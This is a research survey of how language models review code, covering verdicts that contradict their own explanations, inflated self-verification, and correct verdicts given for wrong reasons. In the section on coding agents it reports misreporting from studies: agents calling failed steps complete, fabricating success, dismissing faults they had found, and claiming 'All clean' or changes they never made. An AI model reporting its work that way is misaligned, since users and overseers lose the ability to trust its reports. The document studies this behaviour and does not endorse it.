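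GPT-4o also judged its own reviews. Jin and Chen cite research in which models that evaluate text favour their own output, and GPT-4o was by far the most consistent model. It is impossible to tell from the counts whether favouritism contributed. GPT-4o's low number of contradictory acceptances can be explained without it, because GPT-4o accepted only about 350 programs, compared with almost 1,100 for Gemini. But favouritism might help explain why only 1% of GPT-4o's acceptances were contradictory.

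The models date from 2024 and 2025, and Jin and Chen warn that the rates describe particular versions of models that providers keep updating. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 3.1 answer without first writing out a long chain of thought, so the verdict was the first thing they wrote in these tests. Newer models that reason before they answer might contradict themselves less often, but we can't tell from these counts. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most recent of the five, produced more contradictions than GPT-4o on MBPP, and its contradictions were more balanced than GPT-4o's.

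The programs are also short, self-contained Python functions, each with a brief requirement, unlike most code people review at work. Jin and Chen caution that larger codebases, with hidden dependencies and requirements about speed or security, may give different results.

### An earlier count in security review

Ullah and colleagues had already looked for this kind of mismatch in security reviews, using models they accessed in October 2023. They asked each model about 48 hand-written code samples, with 17 different prompts per sample, for a total of 816 questions. They counted how often a right or wrong answer came with right or wrong reasoning.

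The answer and the reasoning agreed in the vast majority of cases. But every model sometimes reasoned correctly and then gave the wrong answer, as chat-bison did with the filter.

The reported accuracy figures again give an upper limit. GPT-4, the best of the models, got 626 of 810 questions right over the 17 prompts, so at most 184 of its answers (23%) could have been wrong despite correct reasoning. This limit is very loose, and many of the wrong answers were rejections of safe code, because most of the models often called patched code vulnerable.

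The automatic grading, a majority vote of three comparisons, also creates some of these cases by mistake. Ullah and colleagues checked 100 examples by hand and found 7 in which two comparisons had agreed on a wrong result. At that rate, the grading would credit about 13 of GPT-4's 184 wrong answers with correct reasoning that isn't in the text. This weakens the finding that every model has such cases, although the chat-bison review is a genuine example.

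Missing explanations distort the count in the other direction. The two PaLM 2 models often gave answers without reasons. In one test, codechat-bison, the version for code, answered 24 questions correctly but gave reasons for only 15 of them. An answer without a reason can't be counted as a contradiction, so a model that explains its answers less often looks more consistent unless researchers divide by the number of answers that include an explanation.

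### Cases that later studies do not grade

Later studies of security review have better data. They use vulnerabilities from real projects, compare each explanation with a documented cause, and in some cases test more recent models. But they were designed to find correct verdicts with wrong reasons, and their scoring rules discard most of the information about cases where the model describes the bug and still declares the code correct.

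The rules in *Beyond True or False* are a good example. Its researchers gave ten models 114 documented vulnerabilities, each in a vulnerable and a patched version, with two prompts. Every answer had to contain a verdict and a root cause, and GPT-5 decided whether the root cause matched the documented one. This is how the scoring works:

| Code | Verdict | Root cause | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
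| Vulnerable | vulnerable | matches | vulnerability found |
| Vulnerable | vulnerable | does not match | vulnerability missed |
| Vulnerable | patched | not considered | vulnerability missed |
| Patched | patched | not considered | correct |
| Patched | vulnerable | does not match | false alarm |
| Patched | vulnerable | matches | correct |

In the last row, a model gets credit for a wrong verdict if its explanation leaves out the repaired vulnerability or recognises the repair. The third row has no similar credit and scores the same as the second. Readers therefore cannot tell from the final scores alone whether a review is a confirmed case, noticed nothing, or flagged the code for the wrong reason.

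The missing number may still exist. According to the description of the method, GPT-5 judged all 4,560 answers, which would include those in which a model called vulnerable code patched. If those answers had something in the root cause field, the researchers could count the matches. But a model that considers the code patched may well leave the field empty, since it has no vulnerability to explain.

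*DREA* tested newer models, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7, on 100 vulnerable Python functions and their repaired versions. GPT-4.1 compared the model's final analysis with the repair and the public description of the vulnerability, checking four things, including the root cause and how an attacker would exploit it. The researchers applied this check only to vulnerable functions that the model flagged because, they argue, other explanations can't be meaningfully compared with the documented vulnerability.

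Leaving explanations ungraded when the verdict is "benign" is reasonable as long as models follow their instructions. In *DREA*, one model plans an investigation while another searches the project's files. The planning model must answer "vulnerable" if it can describe a plausible path from an attacker's input to a dangerous operation, and otherwise must argue that the code has adequate protection. If it obeys, an explanation that accompanies "benign" never describes the vulnerability, so there is nothing to grade. But a model that describes the vulnerability and still answers "benign" has disobeyed, and the procedure can't measure how often this happens because it leaves those explanations ungraded.

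*QuiLL* comes closest to measuring the reverse case, though this was apparently not its purpose. It tested five models on 30 real-world samples that Ullah and colleagues had collected. With similar examples in the prompt, Gemini 1.5 Flash's answers fell into three groups: right verdicts with right reasons (19.2%), right verdicts with wrong reasons (31.3%) and wrong verdicts with wrong reasons (48.7%). These add up to 99.2%, so practically every wrong verdict was classed as having wrong reasons.

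*QuiLL* gives each answer a score of 0.6 × p + 0.4 × s, where p is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and s is the similarity between the model's explanation and the reference explanation. A wrong verdict therefore scores 0.4 × s. *QuiLL* reports scores of up to 0.33 for wrong verdicts, which implies a similarity of about 0.82. For right verdicts, it treats a similarity of 0.55 as enough for a correct explanation, so at least one explanation given with a wrong verdict seems to have been well above that threshold.

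Such answers are only candidates for confirmed cases. The similarity score, like the cruder comparisons that Ullah and colleagues used, may match a statement with its denial. Some of the wrong verdicts are also about patched code. A person would need to read the explanations to know whether any of them describes the real vulnerability and then calls the code secure.

Outside code review, *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning models, measures "stance consistency", which flags reasoning that contradicts itself even when the final answer is right. In a review of buggy code, a similar measure would detect a contradiction between the explanation and the verdict, but it would not establish that the explanation names the real bug.

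Jin and Chen come closest to having both sets of labels. According to their description, the test that compares explanations with the known bug also covered buggy programs that the models accepted. If those unpublished labels exist, matching them with the contradiction labels, review by review, would replace the upper limits of 47 for Llama and 106 for Mistral with actual counts. It would also show whether Gemini's 129 contradictory acceptances mostly involve real bugs that it found or faults that it made up.

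## When a model checks code it wrote itself

Jin and Chen's models reviewed programs that somebody else had written. Coding tools often have a model judge code it wrote itself, which researchers call self-verification. In some systems that Yu and colleagues discuss, ChatGPT wrote code as the developer, wrote a test report as the tester, and then used the report to fix the bugs. Nobody had measured whether those reports correctly distinguished working code from broken code until Yu and colleagues did, in what was to their knowledge the first comprehensive study of how well ChatGPT checks its own code.

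### What GPT-3.5 caught under three prompts

Yu and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to write programs from descriptions, complete partial programs without introducing security holes, and repair buggy programs. Each prompt told it that the result had to be correct or secure. They then showed it the result and asked for a verdict in one of three ways. The direct question asked whether the code was right. The leading question asserted that the code was faulty and asked whether this was true. The test report prompt asked for a report with a conclusion. GPT-3.5 ran no code for these reports, so even the "actual output" in them is a prediction.

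The table gives the counts. The Python programs are solutions to HumanEval problems. The repair rows add up the results for QuixBugs, in Python and Java, and for a set of buggy Java programs based on HumanEval.

| Work | Prompt | Faulty programs caught | Sound programs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing Python programs | Direct question | 6 of 48 (13%) | 0 of 116 |
| | Leading question | 20 of 48 (42%) | 31 of 116 (27%) |
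| | Test report | 3 of 48 (6%) | 3 of 116 (3%) |
| Completing code securely | Direct question | 1 of 13 (8%) | 0 of 35 |
| | Leading question | 10 of 13 (77%) | 31 of 35 (89%) |
| | Test report | 11 of 13 (85%) | 23 of 35 (66%) |
| Repairing programs | Direct question | 7 of 80 (9%) | 8 of 164 (5%) |
| | Leading question | 46 of 80 (58%) | 85 of 164 (52%) |
| | Test report | 24 of 80 (30%) | 29 of 164 (18%) |

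When asked directly whether its own code was correct, GPT-3.5 said yes for nearly every program. This held in all 18 sets of programs that Yu and colleagues had it write, across 13 programming languages. In each set, it caught at most 17% of the faulty programs this way. In Ruby, GPT-3.5 got 698 of 966 programs wrong and accepted 635 of those as correct.

The last column shows that the assertion in the leading question mostly made GPT-3.5 more likely to reject code of any quality, which explains much of the apparent improvement. For completed code, GPT-3.5 agreed that the code was vulnerable slightly more often when it was safe than when it was vulnerable, so its verdict was no help in finding vulnerabilities. It rejected 58% of failed repairs and 52% of successful ones, which is hardly better. It showed a modest but real ability to tell good code from bad only on the Python programs.

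Yu and colleagues also reversed the assertion, telling GPT-3.5 that the code was correct. It then rejected only 2 of the Python programs, both faulty, compared with 51 under the original leading question. Among the repaired HumanEval programs in Java, it caught 5 of 58 failed repairs instead of 40. GPT-3.5 did not always agree with the prompt, since it still called 18 of the 48 completed programs vulnerable after being told they were not. But its verdicts are weak evidence about the code, because they changed this much when only the prompt's claim changed.

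Ordinary rewording had much less effect. When Yu and colleagues rephrased the direct question without adding a claim, the share of faulty Java programs caught fell from 16% to 14%. Five runs with more randomness in word choice gave similar averages.

GPT-4 did better in a smaller experiment. With the direct question, it caught 9 of the 36 wrong Python programs it had written and wrongly rejected 5 of the 128 correct ones. With the leading question, it caught 23 (64%) and wrongly rejected 19 (15%), a much wider gap between the two rates than GPT-3.5's. With the test report, it caught 3 and wrongly rejected 2. It was weaker on Java, where it caught none of its 38 wrong programs with the test report and wrongly rejected 55 of 136 successful repairs with the leading question.

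In the GPT-4 row for test reports on completed code, Yu and colleagues list 5 of 15 vulnerable programs as caught but give a recall of 0.87. The recall, precision and accuracy in that row all fit 13 programs caught and 21 false rejections, so the counts are probably misprinted.

### A test report that works out the right answer and fails the code

The test reports contain some of the clearest contradictions within a single answer. One concerns cubeSum, the correct PHP function that adds the cubes of the first n even numbers. For n = 3, it should return 2³ + 4³ + 6³ = 8 + 64 + 216 = 288.

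In its test report, GPT-3.5 gave the expected output as 216. In brackets beside that number, it wrote out the sum above and got 288. It then gave the function's actual output, also 288, and concluded that the function was wrong because the actual output did not match the expected one.

This is a contradictory rejection, since the working in brackets shows that the function returns the right answer. The number 216 is the last of the three cubes, so the model may have jumped to the end of the sum. It wrote 216 before the working produced 288 and never went back to compare the two. The case is somewhat ambiguous because the mistaken 216 does support the verdict, so a judge model could reasonably label the explanation "unclear".

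GPT-3.5 gave another contradictory answer about the same function when asked the leading question. It objected that the code cubes every even number from 2 to 2n instead of the first n even numbers, but these are the same numbers. It then offered a corrected version that Yu and colleagues found was identical to the original.

A third example is a calculator that reads an operator after its numbers, as in "2 3 +", which GPT-3.5 had repaired successfully. In its test report, the model tried two invalid expressions and gave the expected result of both as an error or exception. It predicted that the code would raise an error in both cases. Although these predictions matched the expected results, it marked both tests as failed and declared the program buggy. Its conclusion criticized the errors for lacking a meaningful message, which the task did not require.

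Yu and colleagues do not count how often a test report contradicts itself like this. In the cases they describe, the contradiction led GPT-3.5 to reject good code.

### What Yu and colleagues call self-contradiction

They do count cases where GPT-3.5 delivers code and later calls it buggy, which they call "self-contradictory hallucinations". The prompt told GPT-3.5 to deliver correct code, so they treat the delivery as a claim that the code is correct, which the later response contradicts. This differs from describing a bug and still declaring the code correct.

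Under this definition, a model that finds a bug in its own code has contradicted itself. GPT-3.5's review of the sum-of-squares function counts as a self-contradiction, although its verdict and explanation were both right. Its reviews of the other five faulty Python programs it caught with the direct question also count, but its reviews of the 42 it judged correct do not. A model that caught all 48 would have the most self-contradictions, even though its reviews would be the best.

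The count of self-contradictions also includes false rejections. When asked the leading question, GPT-3.5 called 41 of its 48 completed programs vulnerable. All 41 count as self-contradictions, but GPT-3.5 was right about 10 of them and wrong about 31.

When the verdict and explanation within one answer contradict each other, they cannot both be right, because they respond to the same prompt about the same code. But when two separate answers disagree, the later one may just be better informed, since a model reviewing a program can see all of it, while a model writing one has to choose each line before it has seen the rest. The two answers also respond to different questions, and the leading question shows how much that matters. Yu and colleagues point out that disagreements between separate answers leave the developer unsure which one to trust.

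### Wrong programs that look right

For each of the 42 faulty programs that GPT-3.5 accepted, it may have seen the bug and passed the code anyway, or it may have missed the bug. *The Counterfeit Conundrum* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives good reason to think that missing the bug is common. It studies "counterfeits", which are wrong programs that a model wrote and that pass a weak check. On HumanEval, a counterfeit had to pass at least 10% of an enlarged set of tests. One counterfeit should report whether any two strings in a list have the same length, but it compares each string with itself, so it returns True for every non-empty list.

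For each problem, Gu and colleagues collected five correct programs and five counterfeits, so guessing would be right half the time. CodeLlama 34B, DeepSeek-Coder 33B and GPT-3.5 were right about 60% of the time and judged correct programs much more accurately than counterfeits. GPT-4 was right about 80% of the time and was not biased towards accepting programs. The models reasoned step by step before they answered, and the open models also took a majority vote over ten attempts, so hasty answers cannot explain the errors.

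A further experiment suggests how the errors arise. Gu and colleagues removed the task description and asked the models what a program would return for a given input. On inputs where a counterfeit goes wrong, the models other than GPT-4 frequently predicted the output of the correct program, sometimes more often than the counterfeit's actual output. Similarly, a model might predict False for the strings "a", "bb" and "ccc" because a length check should return False there. A model that reads code this way misses the bug and so cannot describe it.

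In one example, GPT-3.5 reviewed a program that was supposed to check that every "<" in a string has a corresponding ">". The program only checked that the two symbols occur equally often, so it would accept "><". GPT-3.5 wrote that equal counts mean every opening bracket has its closing one, and passed the code. This is an ordinary false acceptance, because the explanation repeats the program's mistake and agrees with GPT-3.5's verdict. Yet when Gu and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to write the function itself, it took into account that the closing bracket has to come after the opening one.

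The models were no better at checking a program when the programming problem was one they found easy to solve. Writing a correct solution and recognising a wrong one seem to be fairly separate skills.

A model's own tests can share its misunderstandings too. In *Coding Triangle*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) had several models write solutions and test cases for 200 problems from AtCoder, a programming contest site. When a model judged test cases from the contest, which are all correct, it was right up to 90% of the time. When it judged its own test cases, most of its errors were accepting wrong ones.

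The models' solutions also passed their own tests up to 40% more often than the official ones. When Zhang and colleagues had the models write only the test inputs and computed the expected outputs with a reference solution, the advantage shrank to at most 5%. Wrong expected outputs therefore probably explain most of the 40%, since a model that misreads a problem can write the same misreading into its solution and its tests. In the cubeSum report, the wrong expected output disagreed with the code and caused a false rejection. If the expected output is wrong in the same way as the code, the test report looks consistent and the model wrongly accepts the code.

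Zhang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 recognised its own failures better on the hardest problems than on moderately difficult ones. Most solutions to the hardest problems are wrong, so a model that expects to fail on them will usually be right, and it may not need much insight into the code to do so.

### Is there a bias towards one's own code?

Models accept too much of their own code, but not necessarily because they wrote it. DeepSeek-V3 had a stronger tendency to call its own solutions correct than solutions written by QwQ-32B. However, Gu and colleagues had models judge both their own counterfeits and each other's, and found no evidence that models do worse on their own. The counterfeits fooled other models about as much as they fooled the model that wrote them.

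More recent work suggests that models can barely recognize their own code. Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, showed five commercial models, including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, one solution at a time and asked each model whether it had written it. After correction for each model's tendency to answer yes, accuracy ranged from 49% to 58%, where chance is 50%. When asked to pick their own solution out of two, the models mostly chose the longer one. Claude Haiku preferred its own solutions in a blind comparison of quality, but the preference disappeared once Barkhordar and Thapa removed comments and type annotations and gave the variables neutral names, so it was probably a preference for a style.

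The position of the code in the conversation matters more. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), models wrote patches for real software projects and rated their correctness from 0 to 10. In the baseline, the patch appeared in a user's message at the start of a new conversation. In the other conditions, the model rated the patch in the same answer that contained it or in its next turn. Models gave higher ratings to patches that appeared in their own turns, and the increase was larger for wrong patches than for correct ones.

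This made the ratings less useful. In a new conversation, a correct patch got a higher rating than a wrong one 99% of the time. The figure fell to 92% when the model rated a patch from its previous turn and to 89% when it wrote and rated the patch in the same answer. Even 89% is far higher than the 60% accuracy on counterfeits, which suggests that the wrong patches were fairly easy to recognise. Allowing more hidden reasoning did not consistently reduce the effect.

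Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect. This helps reconcile the results, because Gu and colleagues and Barkhordar and Thapa both presented the code as a new item, and Khullar and colleagues would not expect much bias in that setting either. The bias was strongest when the model had just produced the patch itself. Developers who test a reviewer on a fixed collection of other people's code may therefore overestimate how well it will check code it wrote itself.

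### Coding agents that report success

A coding agent is a model that edits files and runs commands over many steps, then reports to the user. Its statement that the work is complete serves as its verdict on the code. The agent usually writes that statement at the end of the session in which it wrote the code, and these are the conditions that inflated ratings in Khullar and colleagues' experiments.

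*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested nine recent models on 69 long programming jobs, each a chain of 5 to 15 steps in which the agent builds on its own earlier code. Automated checks, mostly hidden from the agent, graded every step. Claude Opus 5.5 sorted 2,157 of the agents' final reports without being shown which model had written each report or whether the step had passed. A second, independent labelling of 209 steps agreed with the first about 95% of the time.

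In 52% of the failed steps, the agent reported that the step was complete and named no shortcoming. In another 26%, it named a failing check, a missing feature or some other unresolved problem and stopped anyway, with a median of 66 minutes left. In the rest, it either gave no final report (19%) or cited the time limit (3%).

Any contradictory acceptances in the reports must be among the 26%. That group would include reports that declare the work finished but mention a failing test, as well as honest reports that the work is unfinished, and the labels don't distinguish between them. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 named gaps most often, in 68% and 52% of their failed steps. The other seven models did so in at most 37%.

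Steps that an agent reported as complete without naming a shortcoming had still failed 57% of the time, compared with 65% for all steps. These reports were more informative for some models than for others. For Claude Opus 5.5, 26% of such steps had failed, compared with 43% of its steps overall. For Grok 4.7, the figures were 82% and 86%, so its reports of success were almost uninformative.

An agent may also notice a fault during the session and leave it out of the report. Zeng and colleagues describe DeepSeek V4.1 Flash finding that its program returned NaN ("not a number") where the documentation required 0. It accepted this because the previous release did the same, and stopped with more than three hours left. In another session, a type checker, a tool that looks for mismatched kinds of data, flagged 11 methods in code by Claude Fable 5.1, which judged them acceptable. Both agents had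 evidence of a fault and dismissed it, much like a reviewer that describes a real bug and wrongly decides that the requirement permits it. Zeng and colleagues write that this happened in many failures but give no count.

*Failure as a Process* (2026), which examines agents that work through a command line, reports that the agent fabricated success in 26% of failed runs, starting at the point where the run could no longer recover. On that account, the false report results from the failure rather than causing it. This does not fit every session that Zeng and colleagues describe, since some of their agents stopped early with a fault they still had hours to repair.

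Real users also receive such reports. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from recorded conversations between developers and agents against the record of what each agent had done. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports. They call such claims "unfaithful", meaning that the record does not support them, not that they misstate how the model reached its verdict.

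Of 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then withdrawn or corrected, 69% overstated what the work had achieved. In one case, an agent filtered a checking tool's output down to its summary line, which showed that the tool had run on 236 files and applied no fixes. The agent reported "All clean", but a later check found a formatting error. In another, an agent listed a button among seven places where it had added a tooltip, although its own search had shown that the button's file imported the tooltip component but never used it.

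## Correct verdicts with wrong explanations

A reviewer can also reject buggy code for a reason unrelated to the bug. Scoring based only on verdicts counts this review as a success, but a developer who reads it will try to fix the wrong thing.

*Beyond True or False* gives an example from Claude Sonnet 4.5 involving a C function that turns the address of a network connection into text. For connections between programs on the same machine, the function copies the address with strncpy, which takes a limit on the number of characters to copy. Even if the limit fits the destination, strncpy can read past the end of the source into adjacent memory when the source is shorter than the limit and has no zero byte to mark its end. This out-of-bounds read is the real vulnerability.

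Claude correctly labelled the function vulnerable but blamed a later sprintf call for writing text without checking bounds. It described the strncpy call as a partial mitigation and "good practice". A developer who trusted this explanation would rewrite the sprintf call and leave the bug in place.

### How many correct verdicts have the wrong reason

Ten other models, ranging from Llama 3.2 3B to Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4, judged the study's 114 vulnerabilities and patches. One prompt gave only the code and its context. The other also named a type of weakness from a standard catalogue and asked whether the code had it. Human experts had checked the documented root causes. GPT-5 labeled the root cause wrong in 725 of the 2,394 correct verdicts (30.3%). The share was 34.6% when the prompt didn't name a weakness and 26.1% when it did.

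Correcting for GPT-5's known error rates as a judge (9% on mismatches, 1.5% on matches) changes this result only slightly. If the errors are evenly distributed, about 685 of the correct verdicts (28.6%) had wrong explanations.

Of the 4,560 answers, 2,394 (52.5%) had the correct verdict, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing, since half of the programs were vulnerable. When a model gets a verdict right by luck, there is no particular reason to expect a correct explanation. Without the hint, Llama 3.1 8B flagged over 80% of the vulnerable functions but gave the documented cause for fewer than 10%.

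The 2,394 also include correct verdicts on patched code, since the models gave only 2,280 answers about vulnerable code. It is harder to say what a wrong root cause means when the vulnerability is gone. *DREA* grades only the vulnerable functions that a model flagged, and its rates are mostly higher, even though its models are newer. Each model reviewed 100 vulnerable functions twice, once seeing only the function and once with a helper model that could search the rest of the project:

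| Model | What it could see | Functions flagged | Right reason | Wrong reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | function only | 39 | 23 | 16 (41%) |
| | whole project | 80 | 36 | 44 (55%) |
| GLM-4.7 | function only | 54 | 29 | 25 (46%) |
| | whole project | 59 | 32 | 27 (46%) |
| GPT-5.2 | function only | 42 | 31 | 11 (26%) |
| | whole project | 53 | 36 | 17 (32%) |

With access to the project, DeepSeek flagged twice as many vulnerable functions, an increase of 41, but the number it explained correctly rose by only 13. When the models' reasoning failed, they often blamed "insufficient input validation", whatever the vulnerability was. That explanation would not help with a case like the one *DREA* describes, where a function in a system for managing drafts checked that the user was allowed to publish, but not that they had permission for the particular draft.

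Even a correct explanation may depend on how the code looks. *Beyond True or False* took 100 small synthetic programs, removed comments and names that gave the answer away, and then renamed variables, inserted dead code and made other changes that don't affect a program's behaviour, leaving the faulty lines untouched. It scored explanations with F1, which combines the share of vulnerabilities a model explains correctly with the share of its alarms that are justified, on a scale of 0 to 100. The average over the ten models fell from 53 to 27 without the hint and from 62 to 48 with it.

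By GPT-5's labels, at most 45 answers describe the real vulnerability and still pass the code, compared with 725 correct verdicts that have a wrong reason. In the published totals, GPT-5, the judge, labelled 2,846 of the 4,560 root causes as mismatches, which leaves 1,714 matches. Of these, 1,669 accompany correct verdicts and 45 accompany wrong ones. Some of the 45 are probably patched functions that a model flagged for an acceptable reason, since the researchers found 14 answers of that kind in a sample they read by hand.

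This limit is less certain than it looks. If GPT-5 also mislabeled 9% of the mismatches that accompany wrong verdicts, it missed about 190 matches there.

### Naming a symptom and naming a cause

An explanation can be partly right. A symptom is what goes wrong when the program runs, and its cause is the mistake in the code. For the faulty sum_squares, the symptom is that the function returns 5 for the list [1.4, 2] when it should return 8. The cause is that int() drops the fraction.

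Jin and Chen measured verdicts and explanations separately. They took the buggy programs that each model had correctly rejected under the longest prompt and compared each explanation with two labels. One label was the type of bug, from six categories such as missing logic, excess logic and operator misuse, and the other was the symptom, such as incorrect output, a runtime error or a program that never stops.

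| Model | Kind of bug matches: HumanEval | MBPP | QuixBugs | Symptom matches (range over the three) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.1% | 70.8% | 58.3% | 94.7–100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.0% | 75.2% | 57.9% | 92.1–97.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 52.0% | 67.2% | 38.2% | 91.2–98.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.2% | 52.2% | 41.7% | 96.0–100% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 50.0% | 65.7% | 58.3% | 94.5–96.8% |

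The high symptom rates are weak evidence that the model understands the bugs. Most buggy functions return wrong output, so a reviewer that rejected every program by saying "this gives incorrect results" would name the right symptom most of the time. A symptom becomes useful when the explanation also gives an input that triggers it, because a developer can run that input and look for the cause.

The rates at which explanations named the right kind of bug are probably too low, because the categories overlap. The fault in sum_squares, for example, could reasonably count as misuse of a function or as a missing rounding step. Explanations matched the label for 81% of the bugs labelled as missing logic, but 55% of the explanations for excess logic and 46% of those for operator misuse named a different category. This pattern would appear if models tended to describe any bug as something missing,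 as the digit-counting review did when it described a wrong value as missing logic. The lowest rate, Gemini's 38.2% on QuixBugs, is also based on few programs, since the percentages fit 13 matches out of 34.

### Credit for bugs that the reviewer never found

A reviewer that calls all code faulty catches every bug, and *RTLReviewBench* measures how much of a model's success comes from this. It covers register-transfer level code, which describes how data moves between a chip's storage elements as a clock ticks. Each of twelve models reviewed 114 buggy modules and a correct version of each, with the same specification for both versions. The models flagged the buggy version in 1,309 of 1,368 cases. An audit of the explanations in those 1,309 cases found that 1,234 (94%) named the real defect, 50 made a false claim, 23 were vague and 2 remained in dispute.

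| Model | Correct modules rejected | Buggy modules flagged (of 114) | Flagged with the real defect named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.8% | 110 | 110 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.3% | 113 | 113 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.9% | 110 | 105 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 53.5% | 111 | 103 |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | 112 | 103 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.2% | 84 | 47 |

Llama gets the most undeserved credit. Its verdicts suggest that it finds 74% of the bugs, but its explanations support only 41%. Llama wrote all 23 vague explanations, and its typical answer was under 30 tokens long, which left little room for explanation.

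GPT-4.1 named the real defect in 103 of the 112 buggy modules it flagged. The claim in *RTLReviewBench* that a weaker reviewer's correct verdict is often a by-product of rejecting everything is therefore too strong for this model. GPT-4.1's main problem is that it also finds defects in code that has none, and it rejected more than half of the correct modules.

One module shows how scoring by verdict can favour models whose explanations are wrong. The specification required every stored value to change only when the clock signal rises, but the module reset its state as soon as a reset signal arrived. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 rejected the module without mentioning the reset, objecting instead to an output declaration that SystemVerilog allows. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly recognised the declaration as legal but also overlooked the reset, and passed the module. Scoring by verdict credits GPT-4.1 and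 GPT-5.4 with catching the bug and counts Gemini as missing it, although only Gemini was right about the declaration.

Wrong reasons were much rarer in the hardware audit than in the security studies. The hardware reviewers had a specification to compare the code with, and the modules were at most 134 lines long. A security reviewer usually has to guess which of many possible weaknesses applies. The hardware audit was also more lenient, since an explanation that only partly identified the defect could still count as naming it.

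### When a different reason is also valid

*DREA* counts an explanation as wrong if it differs from the documented one, even though it may still be true. The judge model agreed with one security researcher on 96% of 50 sampled cases and with another on 94%, but both researchers had the same documentation as the judge, so their agreement doesn't show that the explanations marked wrong were false.

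DeepSeek, with access to the project, flagged both the vulnerable and the patched version of the function in 38 of the 100 pairs, GLM in 25 and GPT-5.2 in 23. These numbers are close to their counts of wrongly explained detections (44, 27 and 17). A model that flags both versions may well be reacting to something the patch left unchanged. That could be a second real vulnerability or an imaginary one, and someone would have to try to exploit it to find out.

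When a model reports a flaw other than the documented one, *Beyond True or False* counts it against the model in vulnerable code but can excuse it in patched code. The 30.3% is therefore a reasonable estimate of how often an explanation would fail to lead a developer to the documented bug. The share of explanations that are false is probably lower.

*RTLReviewBench* handles the objection better because its "spurious" label requires a false claim about the code. A reviewer checked the 50 spurious labels and overturned 2. In one, Gemini 3.8 Flash had relied on a valid logical identity, and in the other, Claude Haiku 5.5 had named the real defect. The reviewer also checked 96 explanations the judges had accepted and found no invented defects. The judges still needed supervision because each rated explanations from its own company's models more favourably, by up to 9 percentage points.

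Claude's review of the strncpy function is still flawed despite this objection. Even if the sprintf call were also unsafe, the statement that the strncpy call was good practice would be false and would steer a developer away from the bug.

### Twelve ways to go wrong

To find out how explanations fail, the researchers behind *Beyond True or False* read 400 answers by hand and sorted the errors into twelve types:

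| Group | Types of error |
|---|---|
| Focus | Examining a part of the code unrelated to the vulnerability |
| Reading the code | Losing track of how data moves; misjudging which paths can run; misunderstanding the logic within a function; misunderstanding calls to other functions or outside systems |
| Argument | Ignoring evidence against the conclusion, such as an existing check; mistaking a surface feature for the cause; assuming something false about the environment or an interface; making statements that conflict with each other |
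| Generation | Inventing variables or functions; building a far-fetched attack from weak clues; filling space with generic remarks |

Claude's review of the strncpy function seems to combine at least two of these errors. Claude mistook a suspicious-looking call for the cause, and it misunderstood what the limit on strncpy protects. The researchers found that such errors often occur together, because a misread line leads to an argument based on a false premise.

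GPT-5 then classified all 2,846 mismatches, and its labels agreed substantially but not perfectly with the human ones. Misread code and faulty arguments were the most common errors for every model. For example, DeepSeek-V3 ignored contrary evidence 109 times, while Grok-4 invented facts only 21 times. Most wrong explanations are therefore about code that exists, which makes them harder to dismiss at a glance.

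The list has no type for a valid explanation of some other vulnerability, so such an answer would have to be classed as one of the errors, most likely wrong focus. The type for conflicting statements covers contradictions within the reasoning, not a verdict that contradicts its explanation.

### Making each step cite its evidence

The researchers' proposed remedy, DAGVUL, trains a model to write its reasoning as a directed acyclic graph, a set of steps connected by arrows that never loop back. Some steps state facts taken directly from the code, and later steps draw inferences from them. A final step either confirms a vulnerability or argues that the code is safe. Each inference must cite the earlier steps it depends on and name the kind of analysis it uses, and the model may not write a step before the steps it cites. For the strncpy function, with made-up sizes, the graph might read:

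```
Step 1 (code fact): The source array holds 100 bytes.
Step 2 (code fact): strncpy may copy up to 4,095 bytes.
Step 3 (from Steps 1 and 2): strncpy can read past the end of the source.
Step 4 (from Step 3): The function is vulnerable.
```

A step that called strncpy good practice would have to cite the sizes, and a reader could see that they point the other way.

The training has two stages. DeepSeek-R1 first wrote reasoning for known vulnerabilities and patches, and the researchers discarded responses that copied the documented answer too closely. They turned the rest into 8,157 graphs and trained two small models on them, each with 8 billion parameters. The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training favours those with a higher reward. The reward is

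R = w₁ × c + w₂ × f

where c records whether every line of reasoning reaches a final step, f records whether DeepSeek-R1 judges that the final step agrees with the documented answer, and w₁ and w₂ are weights. Neither term checks whether the steps in between are true.

The researchers tested the result on 114 code samples that shared no commits with the training data. These are the results for Qwen3-8B without the hint about the type of weakness, with the counts worked out from the published percentages:

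| Method | Vulnerabilities correctly explained (of 57) | False alarms | F1 for reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompt, no training | 44 | 33 | 65.7 |
| Trained on graphs only | 32 | 12 | 63.4 |
| DAGVUL, with both rewards | 33 | 3 | 71.0 |

DAGVUL almost eliminated false alarms, but the model correctly explained 11 fewer vulnerabilities than it had with an ordinary step-by-step prompt. That tradeoff suits a team overwhelmed by false reports, but not one that must avoid missing vulnerabilities. Both rewards mattered. With only the reward for complete graphs, F1 fell to 59.7, below its level before reinforcement learning. With only the reward for the right conclusion, it was 64.7.

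With the hint, the trained Llama model scored 78.9 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's best result was 76.1. Both correctly explained 43 of the 57 vulnerabilities, so the difference comes from false alarms, 9 for the Llama model and 13 for Claude. Without the hint, Claude scored 74.6 and DAGVUL's best score was 71.0.

Some results also leave out answers, because the researchers exclude any output without a readable conclusion. The percentages for Qwen with the hint, where DAGVUL scored 77.5, are consistent with only 76 of the 114 samples being counted. Even after training, about 27% of Qwen's graphs had at least one line of reasoning that never reached a conclusion.

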